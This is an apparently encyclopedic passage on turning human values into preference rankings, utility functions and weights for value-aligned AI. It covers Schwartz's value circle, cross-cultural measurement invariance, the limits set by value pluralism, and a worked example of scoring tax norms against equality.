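# Formalising human values as measurable preferences for machines, and the limits set by value pluralism

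## Values, preferences and numbers: the basic ideas

Formalising human values means turning general standards such as fairness, security or tradition into rankings, scores and weights that a computer program can use. Computer scientists took up this work mainly to build artificial intelligence systems that respect the values of the people they affect, an aim they call value alignment. They borrow lists of values and questionnaires from social psychology, and most of the mathematics from economics and decision theory. Much of the doubt about this work comes from moral philosophy, where value pluralists hold that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one.

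### A hospital with four values

Doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona are working with AI researchers on software that reports how well a medical decision agrees with four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's choices), beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating patients fairly). In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe one of the project's cases. A 73-year-old patient with chronic disease had less than six months to live, and the medical team inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen for comfort. The doctors who reviewed the case judged that the procedure promoted autonomy and beneficence but demoted non-maleficence and justice.

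Naming the four basic values does not settle the catheter case, because someone must first decide whether four is the right number. The doctors added cost efficiency for the hospital, and pain control and quality of life for the patient. The researchers concede that the patient's values overlap with the basic four, so a program that added up beneficence and pain control would count some benefits twice.

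Someone also has to define each value in terms the software can check. A value's grounding is the rule that determines how well each option in a given domain serves it. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2024), in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, describe several months of talks with three doctors about groundings. The talks produced equations for two of the four values, beneficence and non-maleficence. Both equations compare the patient's state before and after treatment on criteria such as frailty, expected survival and discomfort, score the change in each criterion, and combine the scores, though exactly how to score and combine the changes remained open. Autonomy became three rules: inform the patient, respect the patient's wishes about treatment, and do not coerce or persuade. Justice got no variables, because nobody can tell whether a patient's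 treatment was fair without comparing it with what similar patients received.

The four values can also conflict. Under the theory behind them, they have no fixed order and the doctor weighs them case by case. A program has to be given weights, a ranking, or an instruction to let a human decide. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice to a human. Its algorithm scores each action from −1 to 1 on every value and discards an action if another does at least as well on all four values and better on at least one. The user chooses from the remaining actions. But a protocol has to name one required action for each kind of patient, so the user's choice applies to every patient of that kind.

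The equations also depend on whose judgement is used, so equations based on three doctors' judgements reflect only those doctors. The 2024 study planned questionnaires for ten doctors and nurses, and the same method could cover a department, a hospital or a country. Developers who skip such questions still settle them by default. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) complain that AI guidelines too often name values in vague words, which leaves developers to interpret them.

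### What a value is

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as an "enduring belief" that one way of acting, or one end-state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. Shalom Schwartz, who later listed ten basic values, added that values reach beyond particular situations and that people order them by importance. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) lists these alongside eight other definitions. Theorists disagree about whether a value is a belief, a principle or a conviction, but largely agree that it guides behaviour by marking what is desirable. The role of values in judgement is the useful part for computing. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, treats them as the criteria people use to evaluate actions, people and events. A value is therefore a general standard by which people judge actions and states of affairs.

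A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks particular options, such as palliative care and surgery. Two people with quite different values can both prefer palliative care, one to spare the patient pain and the other to save the hospital money.

A norm is a rule that people can obey or break. "The patient must be informed" is a norm, and autonomy is a value that supports it. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) places norms in a system's specification and values in its members, so the norms may not match the members' values.

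The line between values and goals is less clear. Kurt Lewin, another psychologist, argued that people don't try to "reach" fairness as they would a goal; fairness guides them while they pursue other things. Yet Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, says that values refer to desirable goals. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the difference matters in practice to a programmer, because a goal such as discharging a patient by Friday is eventually achieved, whereas a value still provides a scale for comparing later options.

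### Preference relations and utility functions

A preference relation shows which of two options ranks at least as high as the other, for a person or by the standard of one value. It is usually written *a* ≽ *b*, meaning "*a* is at least as good as *b*". If *b* ≽ *a* also holds, the two are equally good; if not, *a* is strictly better. In the hospital, each value has its own relation. Inserting the catheter ranks above leaving it out by the standard of beneficence and below it by the standard of non-maleficence.

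Two conditions turn such a relation into a proper ranking:

- Completeness: for any two options, *a* ≽ *b* or *b* ≽ *a*. One is better or they are exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c*, then *a* ≽ *c*.

A relation that meets both conditions is a weak order, a ranking that allows ties. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) define a person's whole value system as a weak order over the options, built from the groundings of the separate values.

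A utility function gives each option a number *u* so that *u*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*b*) exactly when *a* ≽ *b*. Every weak order on a finite set of options has a utility function. One can be constructed by scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If surgery ranks above drugs and drugs above palliative care on beneficence, their scores are 3, 2 and 1. Conversely, ordering options by a single number always gives a complete and transitive ranking, so a designer who gives every option one overall score has assumed completeness, whether or not anybody checked that people can compare every pair.

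"Utility" here does not imply pleasure or usefulness. Under preferentism, the view that human preferences adequately represent human values, the utility function could also represent a person's values, but the mathematics does not require that assumption.

### What a weighted sum needs

If surgery, drugs and palliative care are scored 3, 2 and 1 on an ordinal scale, the scores show only the order of preference. Scores of 90, 20 and 10 would show the same thing, as would any others that keep that order. It therefore makes no sense to say that surgery is three times as good as palliative care, or that surgery is better than drugs by as much as drugs are better than palliative care.

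An interval scale represents the relative sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order. The only changes it permits have the form *u*′ = α*u* + β, with α greater than zero, like the conversion of Celsius to Fahrenheit. If surgery scores above drugs, and drugs above palliative care, with the first gap twice the second, it will still be twice the second after any permitted change.

Now suppose the patient wants to be left in peace. The treatments' scores for autonomy then run in the reverse order, with 10 for surgery, 20 for drugs and 30 for palliative care. A programmer gives the two values equal weight and adds the scores.

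| Beneficence scores (surgery, drugs, palliative care) | Totals after adding autonomy | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 40, 40, 40 | three-way tie |
| 90, 20, 10 | 100, 40, 40 | surgery |
| 30, 28, 10 | 40, 48, 40 | drugs |
| 12, 11, 10 | 22, 31, 40 | palliative care |

Every row contains the same ranking by beneficence. If the programmer has only this ranking, the winner depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

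Measuring each value on an interval scale would make differences in beneficence comparable with one another, and likewise differences in autonomy. It would not determine how options rank on the sum of the two, because each scale's unit is arbitrary. Doubling every beneficence score has the same effect as doubling the weight on beneficence. The weights in a weighted sum must therefore specify how many units of one value count as much as one unit of another. Changing a scale's zero point does not affect the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every option's total.

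Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with two driving routes. A trip through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency, which is travel time with a minus sign, and −2.0 for sustainability, a measure of fuel. The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway. The highway is therefore preferred, even though the city route is better on the value that matters more to this driver, because the saving in fuel outweighs the loss of time. They warn that the result depends on the units. If the times are in hours, for instance, converting them to minutes with the same weights changes the totals to −218 for the city and −253.2 for the highway, so the city route is preferred. The statement "efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability" therefore has no definite meaning unless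 it specifies the amounts of time and fuel being compared.

### The three steps of value inference

Finding out what people value, in a form a program can use, goes by the name of value inference. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide it into three steps, each of which answers a question:

1. Identification: which values are relevant in this context?
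2. Estimation: how does each person prioritise them?
3. Aggregation: what common value system follows from the individual ones?

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four friends must choose between a private car and car sharing. They identify power, tradition and safety as the relevant values. Each friend rates both options on each value from 1 to 7, and has importance weights that set how much each value counts relative to the others. The values, ratings and weights together make up a friend's value system. The second friend gives the private car 6 for power, since sharing a car means losing control over where it goes, but only 3 for safety, being a poor driver. With weights of 0.2 for power, 0.2 for tradition and 0.6 for safety, the weighted sum is 3.6 for the private car and 4.4 for sharing. The private car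 would score higher if power had a weight above one third.

The first and fourth friends differ in another way. One rates the private car at 7 on every value and sharing at 1; the other does the exact opposite. No change in their weights could alter either one's choice, because their whole disagreement lies in the groundings. (All these sums also treat the ratings as an interval scale with a common unit, so that a step from 6 to 7 for power equals a step from 1 to 2 for safety. Nothing in the numerals guarantees it.)

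The three-step scheme has no separate step for grounding. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that value inference leaves out the problem of learning how well decisions agree with a value, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) calls grounding an often overlooked part of the work. Grounding took most of the effort at Hospital del Mar, while identification took almost none because medical ethics had supplied the four values decades earlier.

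The results of later steps can also lead to changes in earlier ones. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online consultation on Covid-19 rules and whose estimated value system looks very unlike the common one. The list of values may omit something Amber cares about, or the software may have misread Amber's behaviour. Amber may also dispute that the difference is real, in which case the aggregation has to be revisited. Liscio and colleagues want software agents to ask people about such possibilities and use their answers to revise the earlier steps.

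### One basic value or several

Value monism is the view that there is one basic value, such as happiness, and that everything else worth having is worth having because of it. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made pluralism widely known in the twentieth century.

Two values are incommensurable when there is no common unit for comparing gains in one with losses in the other. If freedom and security are incommensurable, no amount of freedom exactly makes up for a given loss of security, so there is no exchange rate for setting the weights in a weighted sum.

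Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. A pair of careers is the standard example. Incomparable options violate completeness, and philosophers dispute whether any exist. Some authors, including Joseph Raz, call such options "incommensurable", so it helps to check whether an author is applying the word to values or to options. Incommensurable values do not always make options incomparable. A treatment that does better on all four of the hospital's values is better by those values, even if the values share no common unit.

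Pluralism is a claim about values themselves, so it would hold even if everyone agreed. A single doctor who accepts all four medical values can still find that they support opposite decisions about the catheter.

Disagreement between people is a separate matter, and it can be measured. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither recommendation won more than 70 per cent of the votes. Every dilemma was designed to set the four values against each other, so physicians presumably disagree less in ordinary practice. In a second exercise, eight physicians judged which values each recommendation promotes or violates. Pairs of them gave the same answer only 59 per cent of the time, and most of the mismatches arose because one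 saw an effect on a value where the other saw none. Physicians may therefore disagree about what to do partly because they differ on how a recommendation affects each value, rather than on how much weight each value deserves.

Chandak and colleagues attribute the variation in physicians' votes to pluralism in clinical judgement, but the votes are also compatible with monism. Two doctors who both believe that only the patient's happiness matters can still disagree about which treatment will bring more of it.

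Relativism is the view that the correctness of a value judgement depends on the standards of a culture or a person. A pluralist can reject this view and hold that autonomy and beneficence are values for everybody, and that a society which prizes cruelty is simply wrong.

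## Choosing a list of values and testing it across cultures

The doctors at Hospital del Mar could take their four values from medical ethics. Designers of a traffic policy or a general chatbot have no such agreed list, so they either borrow one from social psychology or collect one from the people affected. The choice matters because a value missing from the list gets no weight in any later calculation. Anyone using a list in several countries also has to check that people in each understand its items the same way.

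### Rokeach's 36 values

The Rokeach Value Survey, which dates from the late 1960s and early 1970s, lists 18 terminal values, which are end-states such as freedom, equality or a comfortable life, and 18 instrumental values, which are ways of behaving, such as being honest or obedient. People rank each set from most to least important. Rokeach took the terminal values from earlier writings and from interviews with students and residents of Lansing, Michigan, and the instrumental values from a long list of English words for personality traits.

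In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), Schwartz objected that no theory had guided Rokeach's selection of values, and that it left out power and tradition. Schwartz was promoting a rival questionnaire, but later work bears out the objection. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) used a panel of Dutch households to try to rebuild Schwartz's ten values from Rokeach's items, and succeeded with all except power and tradition.

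They also found that some items had not translated well. "Family security" had become "the family" in Dutch, and "inner harmony" is not a phrase Dutch people commonly use. Other items, such as happiness, look more like emotional states than standards for judging anything.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz started from what any human group needs to survive. Individuals have biological needs, people have to coordinate, and groups have to look after their own welfare. Each value is a goal that meets one or more of these needs. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others and break up the group, and self-direction from the individual's need for mastery and independence.

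Schwartz's 1992 theory had ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided six of them into narrower values and added two new ones, for a total of nineteen.

| Group | Ten values | Divisions in the list of nineteen |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | thought; action |
| | Stimulation: excitement and novelty | |
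| Openness or self-enhancement | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself | |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by social standards | |
| | Power: control over people and resources | dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability | personal; societal |
| | Conformity: not upsetting others or breaking rules | rules; interpersonal |
| | Tradition: respect for inherited customs | |
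| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people close to oneself | caring; dependability |
| | Universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature | concern; nature; tolerance |

The two additions are face (protecting one's public image), between power and security, and humility, between conservation and self-transcendence.

The values form a circle in the order of the table, with the last, universalism, next to the first, self-direction. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue in the same action, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who puts personal success first will often have less time for friends who need help, so achievement lies far from benevolence. The circle allows predictions that a plain list does not. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlation with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle.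 In an example Schwartz reports, more than 35,000 Europeans said whether they agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with universalism and hedonism and negatively with tradition and conformity.

Schwartz compares the circle to the spectrum of colours, which people can divide into few bands or many. The number of values is therefore partly the designer's choice. Choosing nineteen allows finer distinctions, but neighbouring values overlap, so adding the scores for both kinds of conformity may count the same concern twice, as with beneficence and pain control at the hospital.

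Researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought were missing from Schwartz's list. The new items correlated as expected with the existing values, and no further basic value appeared. This is weaker evidence that the list is complete than it seems, because the researchers had assigned each item in advance to the value it seemed closest to, and an item can correlate with that value while also measuring something else. A list that keeps only the values people recognise everywhere will also omit those that matter greatly in some places and little in others. Schwartz proposed spirituality as an eleventh value in 1992, for example, but dropped it when it did not emerge as a separate type across the samples. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, add that the list has no separate place for artistic or intellectual values.

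### Moral foundations and the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions

Moral foundations theory is narrower than Schwartz's because it concerns only moral judgement. It leaves out achievement, pleasure and novelty, which the designer of a travel planner would need. Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and other psychologists compared anthropologists' accounts of morality in different societies and looked for concerns that evolution might have prepared people to learn. They settled on five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They later considered liberty as a sixth, and a revised questionnaire divides fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they deserve). Someone designing rules for online speech might prefer this list because it treats fairness and sanctity as concerns in their own right, whereas Schwartz puts equality and justice under universalism.

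To explain social change, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart originally asked people to choose among goals for their country, such as fighting rising prices or protecting freedom of speech, and classed them as materialist or postmaterialist based on their choices. Schwartz points out that the answers depend on the state of the economy. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. Goals for a country are also indirect evidence of personal values. For example, a member of an intolerant fringe group may choose freedom of speech out of fear of the government.

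Inglehart, later with Christian Welzel, went on to use two broader dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on questions about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and combines the postmaterialism measure with questions about happiness, trust, homosexuality and signing petitions. The dimensions come from a factor analysis of country averages. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated answers. On the resulting map, *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren et al., 2026) places Egypt and India among the traditional, survival-oriented countries, Germany and Japan in the opposite corner, and the United States among countries that combine tradition with self-expression.

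Two coordinates are convenient for comparing societies, but they discard most of what a program would need to advise one person. Benevolence and power, for example, have no separate coordinates. A pattern among country averages also might not hold among individuals. Richer countries may be more secular and more trusting even if, within each country, secular people trust others no more than religious people do.

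Hanel and colleagues tested seven value measures by asking 271 psychology students in Cardiff about their values and behaviour. The measures by Rokeach and Inglehart were too unreliable in this sample to enter the main analysis. Of the three measures in that analysis, Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire best predicted mental health, helping others and looking after the environment. Since 212 of the 236 students analysed were women, the result is a reason to prefer Schwartz's list for similar groups, but gives little reason to prefer it for others.

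### Lists drawn from the people affected

The alternative is to draw the list from people's own words. Liscio and colleagues developed a method for doing this in public consultations, including one on Covid-19 rules in the Netherlands. Several annotators each read citizens' comments, which software selected as likely to raise something new, and noted the values they saw. They then met to merge their lists. The merged list fits the subject and uses words that participants would recognise, which also makes groundings easier to write.

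Personality research offers some evidence of what borrowed lists can miss. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, describe an inventory that psychologists built from the way speakers of South Africa's 11 official languages talk about one another. Four of the traits in the usual Western list of five appeared again. Agreeableness did not; in its place came two traits concerned with how people treat others, one positive and one negative. A Chinese inventory likewise has a factor for saving face and keeping up harmony in relationships. These are traits and not values, but nothing suggests that lists of values are immune to the same problem. (Schwartz did add face to the list of nineteen.)

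Locally made lists also have gaps. People who comment on parking will mention convenience and fairness, but hardly anyone will mention a desire for power over their neighbours. The list also depends on the annotators' judgement, and lists from two towns may have no entries in common. Ready-made lists come with tested questions, data from dozens of countries and, in Schwartz's case, a theory of which values conflict. A sensible compromise is to collect values from the people affected and then check them against Schwartz's ten for any that nobody mentioned. A common list is hard to avoid when the system has to compare or combine many populations.

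### The questionnaires and the surveys

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, asks people to rate abstract terms such as "equality" as guiding principles in their lives. Adolescents and people with little schooling found this difficult. The Portrait Values Questionnaires instead describe a person ("It is important to her to have a good time") and ask respondents how much that person is like them, on a scale from 1 to 6, without using the word "value". *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the four instruments.

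| Questionnaire | Items | Minutes | Average reliability, ten values | Samples in which all ten values were distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 10–20 | 0.61 | 30% |
| Portrait, 21 items | 21 | 2–5 | 0.57 | 79% |
| Portrait, 40 items | 40 | 4–8 | 0.64 | 44% |
| Portrait, 57 items | 57 | 4–8 | 0.77 | 80% |

Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to the questions about one value agree. The last column is not a fair comparison of the questionnaires. The 21-item form does surprisingly well there, but its samples all had over 1,000 people from relatively developed countries, and values separate more clearly in such samples.

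The 21-item form is part of the European Social Survey, which has interviewed random samples of residents aged 15 and over every two years since 2002. The survey aims for the equivalent of 1,500 simple random interviews per country, or 800 in very small countries. The World Values Survey and the European Values Study both began in 1981. The World Values Survey covered more than 60 countries in its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, usually with at least 1,200 people in each, and the European Values Study covered more than 30 over roughly the same years. Their joint file combines answers to the questions they shared from more than 150,000 respondents in about 90 countries and territories. Researchers can use it to draw the Inglehart-Welzel map but not to measure Schwartz's ten values. Earlier waves of the World Values Survey included an 11-item version of Schwartz's questions, with one question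 for most values, but Smallenbroek and colleagues warn that it covers the circle of values poorly.

The most detailed questionnaire has been answered mostly by volunteers and students, while the best samples come from the shortest one, so a designer has to choose between detail and sample quality.

### Testing the circle

Researchers usually test Schwartz's circle of values with multidimensional scaling. They first subtract each person's average rating from that person's scores, because some people rate everything highly. They then correlate the values across people, and a program places the values on a plane so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. If Schwartz is right, the points should form a ring in the predicted order.

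To compare countries, researchers rotate each country's map to match a target and calculate Tucker's phi for each of the two dimensions. If *x* and *y* are the coordinates of the same value on the two maps, then

φ = Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² · Σ*y*²).

Identical coordinates give 1. By convention, values above 0.90 count as agreement and values below 0.85 as disagreement.

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, applied this procedure to 53,472 people who answered the 57-item form in 32 languages. On the map for all groups together, the nineteen values appeared in exactly the predicted order. On the dimension that separates personal from social concerns, every group's phi exceeded 0.90. On the dimension that separates growth from self-protection, 40 groups exceeded 0.90, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85. Each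 group was compared with the average map of the same 49 groups, so phi measures how similar the groups are to one another, and the evidence for the theory is the order of values on that average map.

Agreement on the growth dimension was closer in more developed countries, with a correlation of 0.48 between phi and the United Nations' Human Development Index. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that prosperity gives people more freedom to pursue growth. A questionnaire developed largely by researchers in richer countries may also work better there. The choice of questionnaire does affect the result. Average agreement was only 0.53 in an earlier analysis of 53 samples of teachers who had answered the Schwartz Value Survey, compared with 0.95 for the 57-item form on the same ten values.

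There is good evidence that values conflict in similar ways in many countries. A designer can use this pattern to check a dataset, since a sample in which power and universalism rise and fall together probably contains careless answers or a bad translation. But the circle does not determine how much weight any value should get, and two countries with identical circles can have opposite priorities.

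### Measurement invariance

Comparing priorities requires measurement invariance, the property that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers test it with a model in which a person's answer to a question is

answer = τ + λη + error.

Here η is how strongly the person holds the value, λ (the loading) is how much the answer rises when η rises by one unit, and τ (the intercept) is the answer expected from someone at η = 0. The model has three levels of invariance:

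- Configural: the same questions belong to the same value in every country.
- Metric: the loadings λ are also equal. Researchers can then compare how a value relates to other things, such as age or voting.
- Scalar: the intercepts τ are equal too. Researchers can then compare means.

Suppose two questions measure tradition, and both have a loading of 1 in countries A and B, so metric invariance holds. The mean answers are as follows.

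| | Family customs | Religious practices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Country B | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The countries have equal averages but may not be equally traditional. People in B may give an extra point on family customs, however traditional they are, because the translated phrase sounds warmer. In that case B is really half a point less traditional than A. Or they may give a point too little on the other question because they are reluctant to mention religion to an interviewer, in which case B is half a point more traditional. Both explanations fit the table, and surveying more people would not show which is right, because the problem lies in the questions.

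A third question might indicate which of the two is biased. If its means were 4.0 in A and 3.5 in B, two of the three questions would show B as less traditional. A researcher could then let the intercept for family customs differ between the countries and compare them on the other two questions. Statisticians call this partial scalar invariance. It works only if those two questions are not biased in the same direction. Even full scalar invariance has this weakness. If people in B added half a point to every answer about tradition, the intercepts would look equal but B's mean would be too high.

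### What the tests found

Researchers using the 21-item form could separate only seven of the ten values, and had to merge universalism with benevolence, tradition with conformity, and power with achievement. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014), the seven reached metric invariance across 20 countries but not scalar invariance. The 79 per cent in the earlier table is consistent with this, because it refers to maps on which a researcher can draw a boundary between two groups of questions, which is possible even when the values correlate too closely for a statistical model to tell them apart. A program that takes its weights from the European Social Survey is therefore safer using seven values than ten.

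Asking more questions per value seems to help achieve scalar invariance. A comparison of Germany and Poland using the 40-item form found it for nine of the ten values, though in most cases it was partial. An early 57-item form reached full or partial scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values across most of the eight countries studied. Tradition, humility and both kinds of conformity were among the nine that failed.

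Cieciuch and colleagues then asked whether the test was too strict. The exact test requires loadings and intercepts to be identical across countries, which nobody really expects. They used an approximate Bayesian test that allows small differences, assumed to be normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01. All 19 values passed on the same eight-country data, though the researchers had to raise the variance to 0.02 for stimulation, achievement and humility.

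The result depends heavily on what counts as small. With a variance of 0.01, about 95 per cent of the differences should be below 0.2 points on the six-point scale, but differences between countries are often small too. In the later 49-group data, the middle half of the groups differed by only 0.15 points in how important they found personal security. Averaging over several questions reduces the error, unless the errors are in the same direction. Cieciuch and colleagues say that nobody knows how much variance to allow, and they adjusted it until the last three values passed. The approximate test makes comparing means more defensible for tradition, on which the same groups differ by about 0.6 points, than for personal security.

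Scalar invariance clearly failed in the 49-group study, the hardest test so far. Researchers usually accept equal intercepts if the comparative fit index, a measure of fit, falls by no more than 0.01, but it fell by 0.07 to 0.12 in all four groups of values. Metric invariance held for openness, conservation and self-transcendence, and nearly held for self-enhancement after corrections. Because scalar invariance failed, Schwartz and Cieciuch decline to compare the countries' means, but they think metric invariance is enough to compare the order in which each country ranks the values. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism are typically at the top, and tradition and power at the bottom.

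Rankings seem less reliable for values in the middle. If people in one country give an extra point on a question about tradition, tradition may rise above another value in that country's ranking just as easily as its mean may rise above another country's. A habit of rating everything highly doesn't change a ranking, but a bias in particular questions can. The order of benevolence and power probably holds despite any such bias, because they are more than two points apart in the typical group, but the order of face and achievement is less certain because they are only about 0.03 points apart.

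For *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the 57-item form to 9,590 people, more than half of them under 18. The four large groups of values lay opposite each other as predicted, but some individual values were not where the theory placed them. Dependability, a part of benevolence, lay between self-enhancement and conservation, and both kinds of security lay close to universalism. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Chinese collectivism, in which a person's safety is tied to everyone's. However, the 49-group data show a milder form of the same shift, with societal security correlating more with universalism than the theory predicts, so the cause may not be specifically Chinese. Whatever the cause, a program that treats security as opposed to concern for all people would misread many of these respondents.

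Societal security came first in the Chinese ranking, and obeying rules came fourteenth. Obeying rules had come first in an earlier Chinese study, which had 2,569 respondents and used an older version of the questionnaire. The pandemic, the different samples and the changed questions could all have contributed to the difference, and nobody can now separate their effects. A designer who had set "Chinese weights" from the earlier study would have had to revise them substantially.

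Sheppard and colleagues reviewed 233 publications on measures of personality, values and beliefs and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures, so the problem is not limited to Schwartz's measures. They rate his 21-item form, which has partial scalar invariance, among the better ones.

### The dispute over the World Values Survey indices

The indices that Inglehart and Welzel built from the World Values Survey face the same problem, though researchers disagree about whether it is a problem. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the two dimensions of the cultural map and Welzel's index of emancipative values. That index combines 12 questions about children's autonomy, equality between men and women, sexual and reproductive choice, and people's say in public affairs. Alemán and Woods concluded that the measures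 were not comparable across the full range of countries and worked best in a small number of rich democracies. Boris Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, also found that the index failed tests of invariance.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance?*, replied that the tests are misleading. If nearly everyone in a country chooses the end of the answer scale, for example by saying that divorce is never justifiable, the answers hardly vary and so cannot correlate strongly with anything. Loadings then differ between countries because the means differ, even if everybody understands the question alike. They also reject the assumption that the 12 answers must reflect one underlying attitude. An index can instead be a sum of parts, as a country's score for human development combines income, schooling and life expectancy without requiring them to correlate equally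 everywhere. On this view, an index should be judged by how it relates to other things, and countries' emancipative values do correlate closely with how democratic they are.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) argued in reply, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, that the ends of the scale do not explain failures of invariance in general, and that a strong correlation with democracy does not show that the countries' scores are right. Bias can strengthen the correlation, for example if people in democracies are more willing to tell an interviewer that they accept homosexuality.

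For formalising values, Meuleman and colleagues have the better case. A political scientist who wants to predict institutions can tolerate some bias in an index that predicts them well, but a designer who reads a country's score as the importance its people give to freedom needs the score itself to be right. Treating the index as a sum of parts doesn't solve this, because each part is still an answer to a question, and people in two countries may use the scale differently. The point about the ends of scales still holds, however, so a failed test does not prove that two populations mean different things.

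### Differences within a country

Even perfectly comparable country means would describe individuals poorly. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point within each country, and the country means have a standard deviation of 0.33. Differences between countries then account for about a tenth of the total variance (0.11 out of 1.11). If two countries' means differ by 0.33 points and scores within each country are normally distributed, a random person from the lower-scoring country has a 41 per cent chance of scoring above a random person from the other.

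These figures are invented, but the real pattern is similar. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?*, compared several large international datasets and found that people differ much more within countries than between them on most values. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that reflects a shared national culture. Biased questions complicate the comparison, since a difference in intercepts can make countries look further apart than they are or hide a real difference.

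Zhu and colleagues found wide disagreement among US respondents to the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and 1.10 when people divide equally among three answers. Nearly half of the questions scored above 1.0, though this threshold is easier to reach on a ten-point question, where the maximum is 2.30. Religion, income or occupation predicted a person's answer to some questions better than country did.

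People within the same country can also use the questionnaire differently. In the Chinese study, scalar invariance held between men and women but failed between age groups. Wang and colleagues could therefore compare the means of men and women, but not those of teenagers and people in their forties, even though both age groups had answered in the same language.

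## Writing values in a form a program can compute with

Once designers have a list of values, they still have to decide what the program will compare, how to score each item on each value, and how those scores lead to a decision. Computer scientists have proposed several formats for this. One assigns numbers to changes in the state of the world, another to concepts in a graph, a third to actions, and a fourth to options in a ranking.

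### Preferences between states of the world

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. For a given person and value, a function Prf(*s*, *s*′) returns a number from −1 to 1. A positive number means the person prefers *s*′ to *s* by the standard of that value, a negative number means the reverse, and 0 means indifference. For someone who values gender equality, a change from unequal to equal pay gets a positive number.

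Norms alter where actions lead. Without taxes, a worker with *x* euros who receives a salary ends up with *x* + salary. A 20 per cent tax changes that to *x* + 0.8 × salary. To measure how well a norm agrees with a value, the program applies the norm, follows the possible paths through the altered world, and averages the preferences over every step:

alignment = (sum of Prf over all steps of all paths) / (total number of steps)

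If there are too many paths to list, the method samples some at random. Subtracting one norm's alignment from another's shows which norm serves the value better.

Sierra and colleagues try this on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. There are three possible norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes 5 from a gain of 9, 3 from a gain of 6, and nothing from a gain of 3. The value is equality, and one way to define it uses the gap between the players, which is the difference between their totals divided by the larger total. Prf is the gap before a round minus the gap after it.

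Suppose both players start with nothing, one always cooperates, and the other defects in five rounds out of ten.

| Norm | Cooperator's total | Other player's total | Final gap | Alignment with equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 30 | 75 | 0.60 | −0.060 |
| Flat tax | 20 | 50 | 0.60 | −0.060 |
| Progressive tax | 15 | 35 | 0.57 | −0.057 |

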